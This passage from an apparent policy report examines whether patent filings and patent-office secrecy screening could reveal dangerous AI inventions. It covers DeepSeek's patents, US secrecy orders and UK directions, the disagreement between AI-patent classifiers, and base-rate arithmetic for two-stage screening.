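The obvious objection to the sceptics' case is that not every frontier developer avoids patents. Google trains frontier models and still files heavily, with 640 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu also file heavily, and some of their applications concern training. IFI's examples include a Microsoft application on simulating fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to a task) and an Nvidia application on using human demonstrations as training material.

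The case for monitoring partly holds for companies with large patent portfolios, because a reviewer has plenty to read and some of it is about how models learn. But a large portfolio may leave out the same things as a small one. Google can't see inside a competitor's training run any better than OpenAI can, so it has the same reason to keep its best training methods secret. Its 640 patent families don't show what share of its important methods it has patented, or which patented methods it uses in its best models.

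Leaving capabilities out of patents distorts comparisons between developers most. An official who ranked companies by patent filings would put xAI at the bottom because of Musk's opinion of patents, not because of what its models can do. The harm is limited because xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are famous. A regulator can find them without a patent search and, if the law allows it, ask them directly what their models can do. Patent data would be more valuable for spotting a capable developer that nobody was watching.

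DeepSeek was such a developer until January 2025, and is a good test. IFI's 2025 report, published a year before the one that found nothing, listed a Chinese application from March 2024 on building a training data set. A DeepSeek subsidiary in Beijing filed it jointly with several related companies. Those companies had 26 patents, whose main subjects included scheduling programs and allocating computing resources.

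In April 2025, TechNode's *DeepSeek files patent for smarter, more efficient AI data collection* (2025) reported another patent application, from a Hangzhou affiliate, on finding and ranking web pages to download as training data. GreyB's *Deepseek Patents* (2025) counted 14 patents, three of them granted. The zero in IFI's latest report probably depends on which company names IFI searched for.

These applications also break PatentVest's rule, since competitors can't watch DeepSeek collect its data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI developers on openness, gave the company zero on disclosure of both its public data sources and how it crawls the web. One of the applications does describe a crawling method, although filing it doesn't prove that DeepSeek uses the method.

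An official who searched patent records for DeepSeek and its affiliates at the end of 2024 might have found the application on training data and some patents on scheduling. Neither subject would have indicated that the company was weeks away from releasing its low-cost reasoning model.

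## The case for screening applications at the patent office

An official searching for DeepSeek in late 2024 could read only what patent offices had already published. The offices can read each application from the day it arrives, usually many months before the public can, and some applications are never published. Some people want patent offices to use this early access to flag dangerous AI inventions before outsiders can read about them.

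American and British patent offices already check every application for threats to national security, and extending these checks to other dangers has been suggested before. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026), a law review article critical of the American system, cites a 2001 proposal by James Parrett to use secrecy orders against threatening biotechnology patents.

### The American procedure

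The United States first imposed secrecy orders on inventions during the First World War and revived them in the Second. In 1951 it was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan that would have ended the wartime powers and opened the secret applications to the public. That year Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act, which extended the powers to peacetime.

If Tarn files its provisional application on the flaw-hunting program, no examiner will judge whether it deserves a patent, but USPTO staff will screen it for anything that might affect national security if it became public. They screen every application on receipt, including provisional ones, according to *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's examination manual.

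IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) describes a court motion in which the examiners' union said screeners spend little more than two minutes on each application. The work is a side duty for 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners. The union was fighting an executive order that cited national security to end its bargaining rights, so it had a reason to make the screening sound minor. Its figures are at least plausible, since two minutes on each of 600,000 applications a year comes to 20,000 hours, or 800 hours per screener. The government had a reason to make the screening sound important. In Bloomberg Government's *Two More Unions to Push District Court to Block Trump CBA Order* (2025), a USPTO executive says nearly 20% of applications are flagged for further screening, which would be about 120,000 a year.

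If the program looks relevant to defence, the office refers Tarn's application to the agencies concerned. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) coordinates the Defense Department's review. DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* explains that DTSA circulates applications to the armed services and defence agencies, then returns the department's collective recommendations. The Department of Energy also reviews applications. The patent office can't publish an application under review until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later. Tarn also needs a licence to file abroad during the first six months.

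If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, it notifies the Commissioner for Patents, who must issue a secrecy order. There are three types. A Type I order mainly controls exports and allows filing in certain allied countries. A Type II order covers classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. Tarn has no such agreement, so it might well get a Type III order, which forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent. Many Type III orders come with a permit that relaxes this ban.

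The order covers the invention as well as the application. Without a permit, Tarn couldn't describe its loop in a blog post or explain it to an employee who hadn't known about it before the order. Examiners with security clearances would continue to examine the application in a secure location, but Tarn wouldn't get a patent until the government lifted the order, even if the application qualified for one.

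An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed each year indefinitely. Tarn could petition the Commissioner to lift it and, if that failed, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. If Tarn disclosed the invention anyway, the Commissioner could declare it abandoned, and Tarn would lose both the patent and any claim to compensation. Wilful disclosure is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

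Even inventors who obey a secrecy order have trouble getting compensation. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what its head considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. But a company that is barred from showing its product to anyone has no customers or licensees to help prove what it lost. In *Constant v. United States*, the court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could support a claim, but the inventor got nothing after the trial because the evidence was speculative. The Air Force did settle with Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, for $63,000 in 2015, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of documents from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that tracks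 these orders.

### Who receives secrecy orders

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the USPTO's own counts of secrecy orders up to 2024. The 2025 figures come from two second-hand sources. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives the total and the number imposed on private inventors, and the web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) gives the numbers of new and rescinded orders. These figures are consistent with the earlier counts, since the 2024 total of 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 rescinded ones is 6,543.

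| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The examiners' union put the number of new orders at about 50 a year, which is roughly right for 2020 and 2021 but far too low for 2024. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 orders in 2024, and none were imposed on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists defines private inventors as people and businesses that are neither government employees nor contractors, which would include Tarn. Private inventors received 18 orders in 2025, compared with roughly 600,000 patent applications a year, so Tarn's risk is small. Hansen has never had an order come up in more than 25 years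 of practising patent law.

The American system therefore deals mostly with inventions from the government and its contractors. An AI safety programme would deal mainly with private companies, many of them foreign. Under USPTO rules, the office can't show defence agencies any application for an invention made outside the United States. If DeepSeek applied for an American patent on a method developed in Hangzhou, the agencies that recommend secrecy orders wouldn't receive the application.

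### The category list

American screeners use the Patent Security Category Review List to help decide which applications to refer. The current edition is classified. The latest edition publicly available in full dates from January 1971, and the Federation of American Scientists obtained it through a freedom of information request. It includes chemical warfare agents, inflatable boats, noise devices for psychological warfare, and a catch-all entry for weapons systems with components that would produce "a unique result or results".

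Some entries set numerical thresholds. The 1971 entry for solar cells, for example, called for review of any that were more than 20% efficient. A screener with two minutes per application can use such a threshold to separate unusual solar cells from ordinary ones. But thresholds have to be updated as the technology improves. Many ordinary rooftop panels are now more than 20% efficient, so the 1971 entry would flag them.

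The government also released a 2009 edition but blacked out almost everything below the main headings. Nestor found that those headings, such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply", matched the ones from 1971. If the 2009 list covered AI, it did so in the blacked-out entries.

### Britain's automated screening

Britain uses software for the first screening of patent applications. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the head of the UK Intellectual Property Office can issue a secrecy direction, which has much the same effect as an American secrecy order. According to a commentary for businesses on Mondaq, the office runs every application through an automated system within days of filing. The system compares the text with keywords, technology categories, and performance or functional parameters supplied by the Ministry of Defence and other departments. Applications that match may go to the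 ministry for review.

Screening may depend on how well an invention works. For example, a guidance system might meet the criteria only if its stated accuracy passed a certain level. The exact thresholds are secret, but according to Mondaq they probably resemble those in Britain's export control lists. The broad categories are public, and Nestor notes that Britain released a 2008 list with few redactions.

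As a precaution, the office issues a direction if a keyword or drawing might relate to a sensitive area, and the ministry investigates afterwards. In 2024 the office issued 61 directions on about 20,000 applications, a rate of 0.3%, compared with about 0.06% in the United States. Defence companies received 48 of the 61, and a private inventor received one.

Precaution works only if somebody later removes the restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. The office must review each direction within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that, but it released only seven in 2024, down from 186 in 2013. A direction stays in force even if the applicant withdraws the application.

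The most useful feature of the British law for AI is that its legal test covers public safety as well as national security. A program that helps criminals shut down hospital computers could meet the public safety part of the test even if it had no military use.

### What an AI entry could contain

No AI category is publicly known on the American list. Mondaq's examples of inventions that stay secret longest in Britain are mostly nuclear, cryptographic, and sensor or guidance technology, and they include no AI category. No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the American counts are broken down by agency and type of order, not by subject. Outsiders usually learn what an order covered only after the government lifts it and grants the patent, and the Federation of American Scientists lists just six such patents for fiscal 2014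 and three for 2015.

Cryptography is the closest known precedent, because a cipher is also a mathematical method that runs as software. Officials have long been willing to restrict cryptographic inventions, so the lack of a physical device wouldn't prevent them from restricting an AI method.

The simplest AI entry would describe a function, such as "programs that find unknown flaws in other software and write code to exploit them". A screener could recognise an application like Tarn's from that description, and the British software could search for "language model" near "exploit". But security companies build very similar tools to protect their customers. Since dangerous inventions are rare, even a careful entry would flag mostly harmless ones.

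The 1971 list would have narrowed the entry with a number. For AI, this might be the share of known flaws that a program finds in a standard test, or the computing power used to train the model. But Tarn's success rate would change with every new language model it used, whereas a solar cell's efficiency is a property of the cell described in the application.

Some applications contain figures that an official could compare with a threshold. OpenAI's Whisper patent, for example, includes training hours and performance charts. But applicants don't have to report how well a model performs, and Tarn could explain its loop completely without mentioning a success rate.

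If Tarn knew the threshold, it could leave the number out. According to Mondaq, deliberately evasive drafting can threaten a patent's validity. That risk might deter a company whose invention is a more accurate sensor, because the company may need to state the accuracy to describe the invention. It would deter Tarn less, because Tarn's test results are separate from its method.

An AI entry would therefore work better if it described functions and left performance to a follow-up letter. Officials would still have to rely on Tarn to describe the relevant function in its application. They wouldn't have to if tests of the model itself triggered the review.

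### What a secrecy order leaves undone

If a defence agency put Tarn's program under a secrecy order, criminals couldn't read about the loop in a patent, but Tarn could still run the program because the Invention Secrecy Act doesn't forbid private use. The Act punishes disclosure and unauthorised foreign filing. It doesn't provide for safety tests, so the government might never learn whether the program can break into operating systems. Under a strict order, Tarn would also need permission before explaining the method to outside testers.

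A supporter of screening can reply that the office could send a flagged application to a government body that tests AI systems, which would then contact Tarn, without imposing secrecy. But this would probably need a new law. The USPTO must keep unpublished applications confidential unless disclosure is necessary to carry out an Act of Congress or its director finds special circumstances. The Invention Secrecy Act lets defence agencies see these applications to decide whether the inventions should be kept secret, which is a different purpose from testing software.

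A secrecy order also comes too late if the inventor publishes before filing, and Nestor argues that a 2013 reform gave American inventors more freedom, and even some incentive, to do so. This gap is serious in AI. OpenAI had already released Whisper when it applied for the patent, so a secrecy order on that application would have concealed nothing important. A test could still have been useful, because releasing a model doesn't reveal everything it can do.

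### Whether screening would drive firms away from patents

In 1980 a congressional committee complained, in a passage Nestor quotes, that inventors outside the defence world had to choose between publishing without protection and applying for a patent at the risk of "Government confiscation of their ideas". An AI developer can avoid both by keeping its method as a trade secret. If screening pushed more developers to do this, officials would no longer learn of inventions they can now read about after 18 months.

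Private inventors received 18 orders in a year, so the current risk is probably too low to have this effect. An AI category that led to hundreds of orders on private companies could change that quickly, and patent lawyers would tell their clients about the risk. The risk is worse in Britain, where a company can't escape a direction by withdrawing its application.

A letter with questions would deter companies from filing much less than an order would. A few such letters would be a minor burden for heavy filers such as Google and Microsoft, and most of today's applicants would keep filing. The gentler approach would not bring in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already file so little that screening would reveal few of their methods however the government handled it.

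### Free speech

Nestor's main legal objection is that a secrecy order is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which American courts are especially hostile to. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing classified documents about the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court applied a heavy presumption against prior restraint and ruled for the newspapers. Nestor asks how the government could then justify silencing private inventors about ideas that never belonged to it.

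The comparison has limits, because instructions for building a weapon could do more direct harm than a history of a war. Nestor accepts that some inventions would justify a restraint and that the Act as a whole may be constitutional. The stronger claim is that a particular order against a private inventor may be unconstitutional.

Such an inventor would struggle to get a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) described orders on private inventors as particularly vulnerable to a free speech challenge, but noted that nobody seemed to have brought one. The Damnjanovics brought one the following year, after the government had lifted the order on their missile defence. The court held that they no longer had standing because the restriction on their speech had ended. If they had sued earlier, they would have had to argue their case without disclosing the invention, and the government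 might have had the case dismissed to protect state secrets.

Nestor proposes that courts should be better able to review an order while it is in force, and that inventors should keep the right to challenge it afterwards. The government should also publish enough of its category list to warn inventors what might attract an order. Britain's release of its 2008 list suggests that officials can publish a good deal safely, though they may worry that an adversary could piece together military weaknesses from such a list. For AI, however, a public list would also show applicants which words to avoid.

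A flag that led only to questions or a voluntary test wouldn't ban any speech, so most of this objection applies to secrecy orders and not to screening itself.

### How far the remit could stretch

Once an office has a system for flagging applications, officials may find other uses for it. From 1994 to 2015, the USPTO ran a separate programme, the Sensitive Application Warning System, in which examiners alerted their superiors to applications on sensitive subjects. Law360's *Secret Patent-Examination Program* (2015) reports that the office-wide list had 14 subjects, including inventions of "pioneering scope", those likely to attract unwanted media coverage, and those that seemed silly. According to *U.S. ends program flagging 'sensitive' patent requests* (Chung, 2015), the flagged subjects also included AIDS vaccines and abortion devices.

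The US patent office's Sensitive Application Warning System (SAWS) is the nearest American precedent for flagging applications without secrecy orders, and it is discouraging. The office said that flagged applications faced the same legal standards as others and typically made up about 0.04% of those pending. When it ended the programme, it concluded in *Sensitive Application Warning System* (USPTO, 2015) that the flags had provided "minimal benefit". Bott (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Upholds Patent Denial In SAWS-Bias Challenge*, reports that an appeals court ruled in October 2026 against an inventor who said the flagging of an engine application had violated his constitutional rights. An AI programme could avoid some of these problems with a narrow public remit and a definite next step after each flag, both of which SAWS lacked.

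The government has also considered using secrecy much more broadly. In April 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on whether the United States should block the publication and grant of patents that would harm its economic security. Under such a rule, an AI training method could be kept secret because it would help foreign competitors, even if it posed no danger to anyone. Officials who see AI as an economic race would have a reason to use the rule often.

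The inquiry did not change the law. A year later, the USPTO still described limits on disclosure as a matter of national security, which remains the legal test. Its November 2025 notice lists the same three types of secrecy order, with none for economic harm (Federal Register, 2025). Congress would have to amend the Act to add an explicit one. But "national security" is broad enough for agencies to restrict far more inventions without new legislation, as they did between 2020 and 2024, when new orders rose from 45 to 356 a year.

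## How reliably AI inventions, and risky ones among them, can be picked out

An agency screening patent applications, or an official searching patents that are already public, would first have to identify the AI inventions and then pick out the few that deserve a safety review. Researchers have worked on the first task for years without agreeing on what counts as an AI patent, and hardly anyone has tested a method for the second.

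### Four ways to define an AI patent

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so analysts make their own. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four definitions of AI to all the patents the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019. Tarn's flaw-hunting program shows how the four differ.

The simplest method is a keyword search. Hötte and colleagues searched patent titles, abstracts, claims and descriptions for more than 40 terms taken from an earlier economics paper. They found that four terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) would have caught most of the same patents. Tarn's description would probably use one of these while explaining what a language model is, so the search would find it. The search would also find a patent for a better factory robot gripper that involves no AI.

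The second method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one paper that Web of Science, a database of academic literature, files under artificial intelligence. The reasoning is that an invention built on AI research is an AI invention. But only about a third of the American patents granted in 2019 cited any scientific work, and patents that do are often in biology. Drug manufacturers account for 17% of the patents found this way, compared with about 1% of those found by each of the other methods. Tarn's patent would count only if Tarn or the patent examiner had happened to cite an AI paper.

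WIPO's method mixes classification codes with phrases. D’Alessandro (2025), in *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, describes it as three searches, of which a patent has to satisfy only one:

1. The patent has a detailed classification code closely tied to AI.
2. Its title, abstract or claims contain a phrase specific to AI.
3. Its title, abstract or claims contain a vaguer term from computing or mathematics, and it also has one of a set of broader codes.

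If Tarn's lawyers called the language model an "input generator" in the claims and abstract, and named it only in the description, the second search would miss it. WIPO's method would then depend on the codes and the vaguer terms.

The fourth method is the USPTO's classifier, a program trained on examples to recognize AI patents. It uses abstracts and claims, so it could also miss Tarn's patent because of the same drafting choice.

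### How little the definitions agree

| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2000–09 | Growth, 2010–19 | Share held by top four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% | 11.7% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 132% | 91% | 17.4% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 121% | 302% | 16.2% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 116% | 107% | 17.7% |

(The last column covers only patents owned by companies.)

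At least one of the four methods labelled 732,000 patents as AI, but all four agreed on only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%. This slightly overstates the disagreement, because the keyword method labelled so few patents that complete agreement could not have exceeded about 7%. But even among the patents it labelled, fewer than one in five were also labelled as AI by all three other methods. Any two methods agreed on at most about 20% of the patents that either of them labelled.

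Even a broad definition may miss AI inventions. The USPTO classifier produced by far the largest set, yet it left out about 137,000 patents that another method included. Some of these, such as robot grippers, are presumably not AI, but others may be AI inventions that the classifier missed.

The choice of method also affects whether growth in AI patenting appears to have sped up. The keyword count shows slow growth in the 2000s and then a near quintupling in the 2010s, while the USPTO's count shows patenting roughly doubling in each decade, slightly more slowly in the second. Estimates of AI's share of all inventions also vary widely. Hötte and colleagues estimated that AI made up between 3% and 17% of American patents in 2019, depending on the method. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which describes joint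 work with the OECD using another mix of terms and codes, put the share at just over 2.3% of inventions in 2017.

IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the five largest owners under all four definitions, but the names lower down depend on the definition. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is fourth in the keyword ranking and missing from the other three top tens. Apple is fourth by science citations, while Samsung, which is in the top five under the other definitions, isn't in that top ten. An official who wrote to the ten largest owners would reach different companies depending on the definition, a technical choice that few readers of the ranking would notice.

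Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods and don't name a best one. They say their comparison doesn't deal with safety, and their data stop before large language models became common. A safety reviewer who is tracking a trend should pick one definition and keep to it, but one who is searching for particular inventions should combine all four, because reading an extra document takes a few minutes and missing one might matter a great deal.

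### How the USPTO's classifier works

The USPTO's classifier is public, covers the most documents and comes closest to what a patent office would use for screening. The office released the first version in 2021, and the four-way comparison used that version, according to its preprint, *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022). *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier's successor, which covers 15.4 million American patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023.

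The classifier is really eight separate models, one for each of these technologies:

- machine learning
- natural language processing
- speech
- computer vision
- planning and control
- knowledge processing, which means storing facts and deriving new ones from them
- AI hardware
- evolutionary computation, which improves a solution by trying random variations and keeping the best

A document counts as AI if any of the eight models classifies it as AI. This definition is very broad and includes much that predates the methods behind today's chatbots. A reviewer interested in AI agents could look only at the results for language processing and planning.

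Each model learned from two groups of documents. The first group, the "seeds", contains patents that almost certainly belong to the technology because several patent classification systems all placed them there. The second group, the "anti-seeds", is a random sample of documents with no close link to the seeds. To exclude linked documents, the team set aside the seeds, their family members, the patents they cited or that cited them, and patents with similar codes, then repeated the family and citation steps. The machine-learning model had 1,045 seeds and almost 15,000 anti-seeds.

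The weakness of this approach is that anti-seeds are too easy to classify. A model that has learned to tell a neural network from a door hinge may still misclassify a thermostat that adjusts itself to past readings. For the 2023 version, the team added borderline cases. A simpler model picked out documents that it rated close to 50% likely to be AI, and graduate students in AI labelled them. The team retrained that model after every ten labels to choose the next documents. The students labelled 1,147 documents, of which only 31 were about machine learning. The team gave these few examples extra weight in training so that the thousands of easy ones wouldn't dominate. It also added documents that patent examiners had labelled and some recent AI patents.

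The other big change was in how the models represent text. The first version turned each word into a fixed list of numbers, so "network" got the same numbers in "neural network" and "telephone network". The new version uses BERT for Patents, a language model that was trained on more than 100 million patent publications and represents each word according to the text around it.

Each of the eight models gives a document a score between 0 and 1. By default, anything from 0.5 upwards counts as AI, but users get the raw scores and can move the threshold. A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. The threshold also affects the total, because of a simple identity:

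documents flagged × precision = true AI documents × recall

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of true AI documents that the classifier found, so if recall is higher than precision, the classifier has flagged more documents than there are true AI documents. Pairolero and colleagues think this happens at the default threshold, where the new version flags about 50% more documents a year than the old one. They suggest a threshold of around 0.86 for anyone who wants a realistic total. A safety reviewer searching for individual inventions would want a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

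### How accurate it is

The 2023 version of the classifier has a published precision of 68.18% and a recall of 78.95%, compared with 50% and 21.05% for the original. The team calculated these figures only from documents on which the two versions disagreed, so the figures don't measure how the classifier performs on patents in general.

The headline figures also come from only 30 documents. The two versions gave opposite answers on every document, so exactly one was right each time. The new version was right on 19 and the old one on 11. Thirty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The two recall figures add up to 100% because exactly one version had found each true AI document in the sample. The sample could not include AI patents that both versions missed.

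It is unclear whether these 30 documents represent AI as a whole. Pairolero and colleagues say they reviewed 229 disagreements across the eight technologies. Their results table has rows for only seven of them, plus one for "any AI", and these eight rows add up to 229, so the "any AI" row may be the missing technology, evolutionary computation. Across all 229 disagreements, the new version was right 135 times (59%). It is probably the better of the two, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

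A second review gave a worse result. Three people each read 100 documents, chosen at random from those that only the new version had labelled as AI. They agreed with the label in 38.67% of cases. Up to 2020, the new version had added about 1.1 million documents that the old one rejected, so if that rate holds, around 680,000 of them aren't AI. The rate is uncertain, since one reviewer accepted 59% of the documents and another only 20%.

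The best guide to performance on ordinary patents is an older test of the original version on 368 documents drawn at random from outside its training data. Precision was 40.5% and recall 37.5%, so most of the documents it flagged were not AI patents, and it missed most of the AI patents in the sample. The 2023 version has no comparable result because the team used those 368 documents to help train it.

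The software causes only some of the errors in identifying AI inventions. On the random sample, USPTO examiners scored 34.8% for precision and 81.6% for recall, presumably because their colleagues often disagreed with them about what was AI. Many applications describe a program that receives data, processes it and controls something, and people differ on when such a program counts as AI.

AI hardware was the weakest category in the manual review. The new version flagged 18 documents as AI hardware, but only five were, and it found only five of the 12 that it should have. The old version did better. 58% of the documents it flagged were AI hardware, and it found 58% of those that were. Patents on AI software usually mention the computer it runs on, and a chip that speeds up AI may also speed up other computing. This is a serious gap for a safety reviewer, because computing power strongly affects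 what a model can do.

A stricter threshold wouldn't remove all of these errors. The two versions disagreed on 70% of the documents that either one labelled as machine learning. In 42% of those disagreements, one version gave a score of at least 0.9 and the other 0.1 or less, so at least one was wrong with high confidence.

### Newer classifiers

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3% for a newer language model trained on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds. The paper compares these figures with the USPTO's 40.5% and 37.5%, but the two tests were very different. Fang and colleagues used seeds and anti-seeds held back from training, which are mostly easy cases, while the USPTO's figures come from the original version and from documents picked at random. When the USPTO team held back some of its own training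 data, the 2023 machine-learning model reached a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 93.5%, even though those data included borderline cases.

Fang and colleagues have better evidence that their classifier is an improvement. They compared the patents that only their classifier labelled as AI with those that only the other system did. The first group was more closely linked by citations to patents that both systems labelled as AI, and in most fields its vocabulary was also closer to theirs. This suggests that the classifier's choices are better on average but doesn't show how often they are right. The classifier labels 21.2% of the American patents granted in 2023 as AI and 20.5% of the Chinese ones. A reviewer comparing the two countries could at least use the same definition for both.

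D'Alessandro built two classifiers, one for learning and reasoning software and one for robots and other autonomous machines. Both score above 0.90 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. They need only an English title and abstract, so they are easier to use on patents from many countries. Wu, Min and colleagues, in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, also found that widely used methods perform badly. They plan to keep their own improved dataset up to date.

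For safety purposes, AI inventions can probably be identified more reliably than the USPTO's scores suggest. Most errors seem to involve borderline inventions, such as control systems and ordinary data processing. A program built around a large language model is seldom borderline if its abstract or claims mention the model.

### Choosing the risky ones

There are too many definitions of "AI" but no standard label for "risky". Training a risk classifier the way the USPTO trained its AI classifier would require hundreds of AI patents known to be dangerous and thousands known to be harmless. No such collection seems to exist, and even a large one wouldn't guarantee good results. *A Comprehensive Survey on AI-based Methods for Patents* (Shomee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists programs that predict a patent's official subclass. Their F1 scores were only about 0.56 to 0.75, even though some were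 trained on millions of patents.

Patent text also reveals little about harm, because applicants describe what their inventions are good for. For example, *Mining Patents with Large Language Models Elucidates the Chemical Function Landscape* (2023) describes a model that predicts what a molecule does, using labels drawn from patents. When the researchers gave it the nerve agent VX and mustard gas, its predictions gave no obvious sign that either was a weapon. It did better on fentanyl, morphine and LSD, identifying their main effects with moderate confidence, because companies make money from drugs that act on the brain and so describe such effects in patents. A classifier trained on AI patents would probably miss harms for the same reason. Tarn, for instance, would truthfully present its program as a way to make software safer.

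*The TIM Dual-use dashboard* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the European Commission's research centre runs to search more than 102 million patents, scientific abstracts and EU-funded projects for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The tool uses over 380 keyword queries. Most of its categories follow the EU's export control list, and seven others cover emerging technologies that the list mostly leaves out, including AI and cyber-surveillance. A match means that sharing the document may require an export licence, subject to closer review.

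This works best where the control list describes a specific item, such as a piece of nuclear equipment, because almost any document on that subject is worth checking. But AI is used for reading lung scans and recommending films as well as for automated hacking, so queries for AI would find Tarn's application along with an enormous number of harmless ones. That may be acceptable for the tool's main purposes, which are to map research and show universities where they need to be careful, but the results would be much less useful for deciding which company to investigate.

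Biologists have also screened for risky research, though in papers rather than patents. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened about 52,000 preprints from bioRxiv, a website where biologists share papers before formal review. It applied a word filter, then had a language model score the papers' metadata for signs of dual-use research. The model used 17 categories based on American and international oversight rules, including nine for research of concern and three for pathogens that could cause pandemics. A screen for AI inventions could use the same two steps, but officials would first have to write the categories.

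The EU's AI Act sets official risk levels for AI, but they can be hard to apply. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used legal expertise, a language model and manual checks to sort 628 German AI startups by their riskiest product or service, and reached no firm conclusion on 69 of them (11%). Patents would be even harder to sort, because the Act's levels depend largely on how a system is used and a patent may cover many uses. The levels also don't always match the risks a safety review would look for. A program that sorts job applicants can count as high-risk because it affects people's rights, while a flaw-hunting program like Tarn's doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk uses.

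Instead of training a special classifier, an agency could ask a general language model to read each application and judge the danger, but recent evidence on cybersecurity gives some reason for caution. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested leading models on 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities, each split into three phases that run from analysing a flaw to writing code that exploits it. It scored how much each answer reduced the work left for an attacker, and found that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. A model might do better if it only had to classify patents, not answer requests. But it would still have to make much the same judgement about Tarn's program: how far the method would take someone towards a real attack.

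### 36 real flags among 20,000

Suppose an agency screens 400,000 AI applications in a year, a little below WIPO's count of AI patent families published in 2025, and 40 of them deserve a safety review. The agency's classifier correctly flags 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless applications, which would be an excellent result compared with the tests on random patents.

The classifier finds 36 of the 40 risky applications. It also flags 5% of the other 399,960, or 19,998 harmless ones. Of the 20,034 flagged applications that officials receive, one in 556 is risky, a precision of 0.18%. Reading them at half an hour each would take about 10,000 hours, or five or six people working full time for a year. Most reviewers would go for weeks without seeing a risky application, and they might well miss the ones they did see.

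Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than improving recall. A classifier that caught every real case but had the same false-alarm rate would find four more of them and still flag almost 20,000 harmless inventions. If the false-alarm rate instead fell from 5% to 0.1%, officials would have about 400 false alarms to review, and roughly one flag in 12 would be real.

These figures assume that the agency has already found the AI applications. If it used the original USPTO classifier, which has a recall of 37.5%, only 15 of the 40 might reach the risk screen, which would then find 13 or 14. The true loss would probably be smaller, since dangerous AI inventions are likely to be more recognisable than the average AI patent. Even so, an agency would do better to search all applications for worrying functions than to discard those an AI classifier had rejected.

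### Adding a second stage

The usual way to deal with so many false alarms is to add a second screening stage. The first stage can be quick and crude, and a slower method then examines only what it flags. In British patent screening, software does the first stage and the Ministry of Defence does the second.

Suppose a language model reads the 20,034 flagged applications in full, and that it also keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the harmless ones. The results would be:

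| | Real cases left | Harmless applications left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI applications | 40 | 399,960 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 36 | 19,998 | 0.18% |
| After the second stage | about 32 | about 1,000 | 3.1% |

About one in 32 flagged applications would now be risky, and one person could read all the flagged applications in three or four months. To raise that share to one in ten, the second stage would have to keep fewer than 1.5% of the harmless applications.

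Two stages miss a few more real cases than one. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, and applications that the first stage rejects never reach the second. The first stage should therefore be set to flag too many applications rather than too few. If it caught 95% of the real cases and flagged 10% of the harmless ones, about 34 real cases and 2,000 harmless applications would remain after the second stage.

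The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the second stage's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. The harmless applications that get through the first stage are the ones that most resemble dangerous ones, so a language model reading the same text might wrongly flag many of them too. If it flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, officials would face about 4,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 124 would be correct.

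A second stage works better if it uses new information, such as Tarn's answers to a short letter. Sending a thousand such letters a year would be a lot of work for a small agency, but not an unreasonable amount.

The agency would also have trouble checking the 90% recall assumed in this example. With 40 relevant applications in 400,000, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. To find 30, the number of documents behind the USPTO's headline figures, the agency would have to read about 300,000 applications. It could instead add made-up applications like Tarn's and count how many the screen caught, but that would measure recall only for dangers its staff had already thought of.

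## What citations reveal about influence and harmful use

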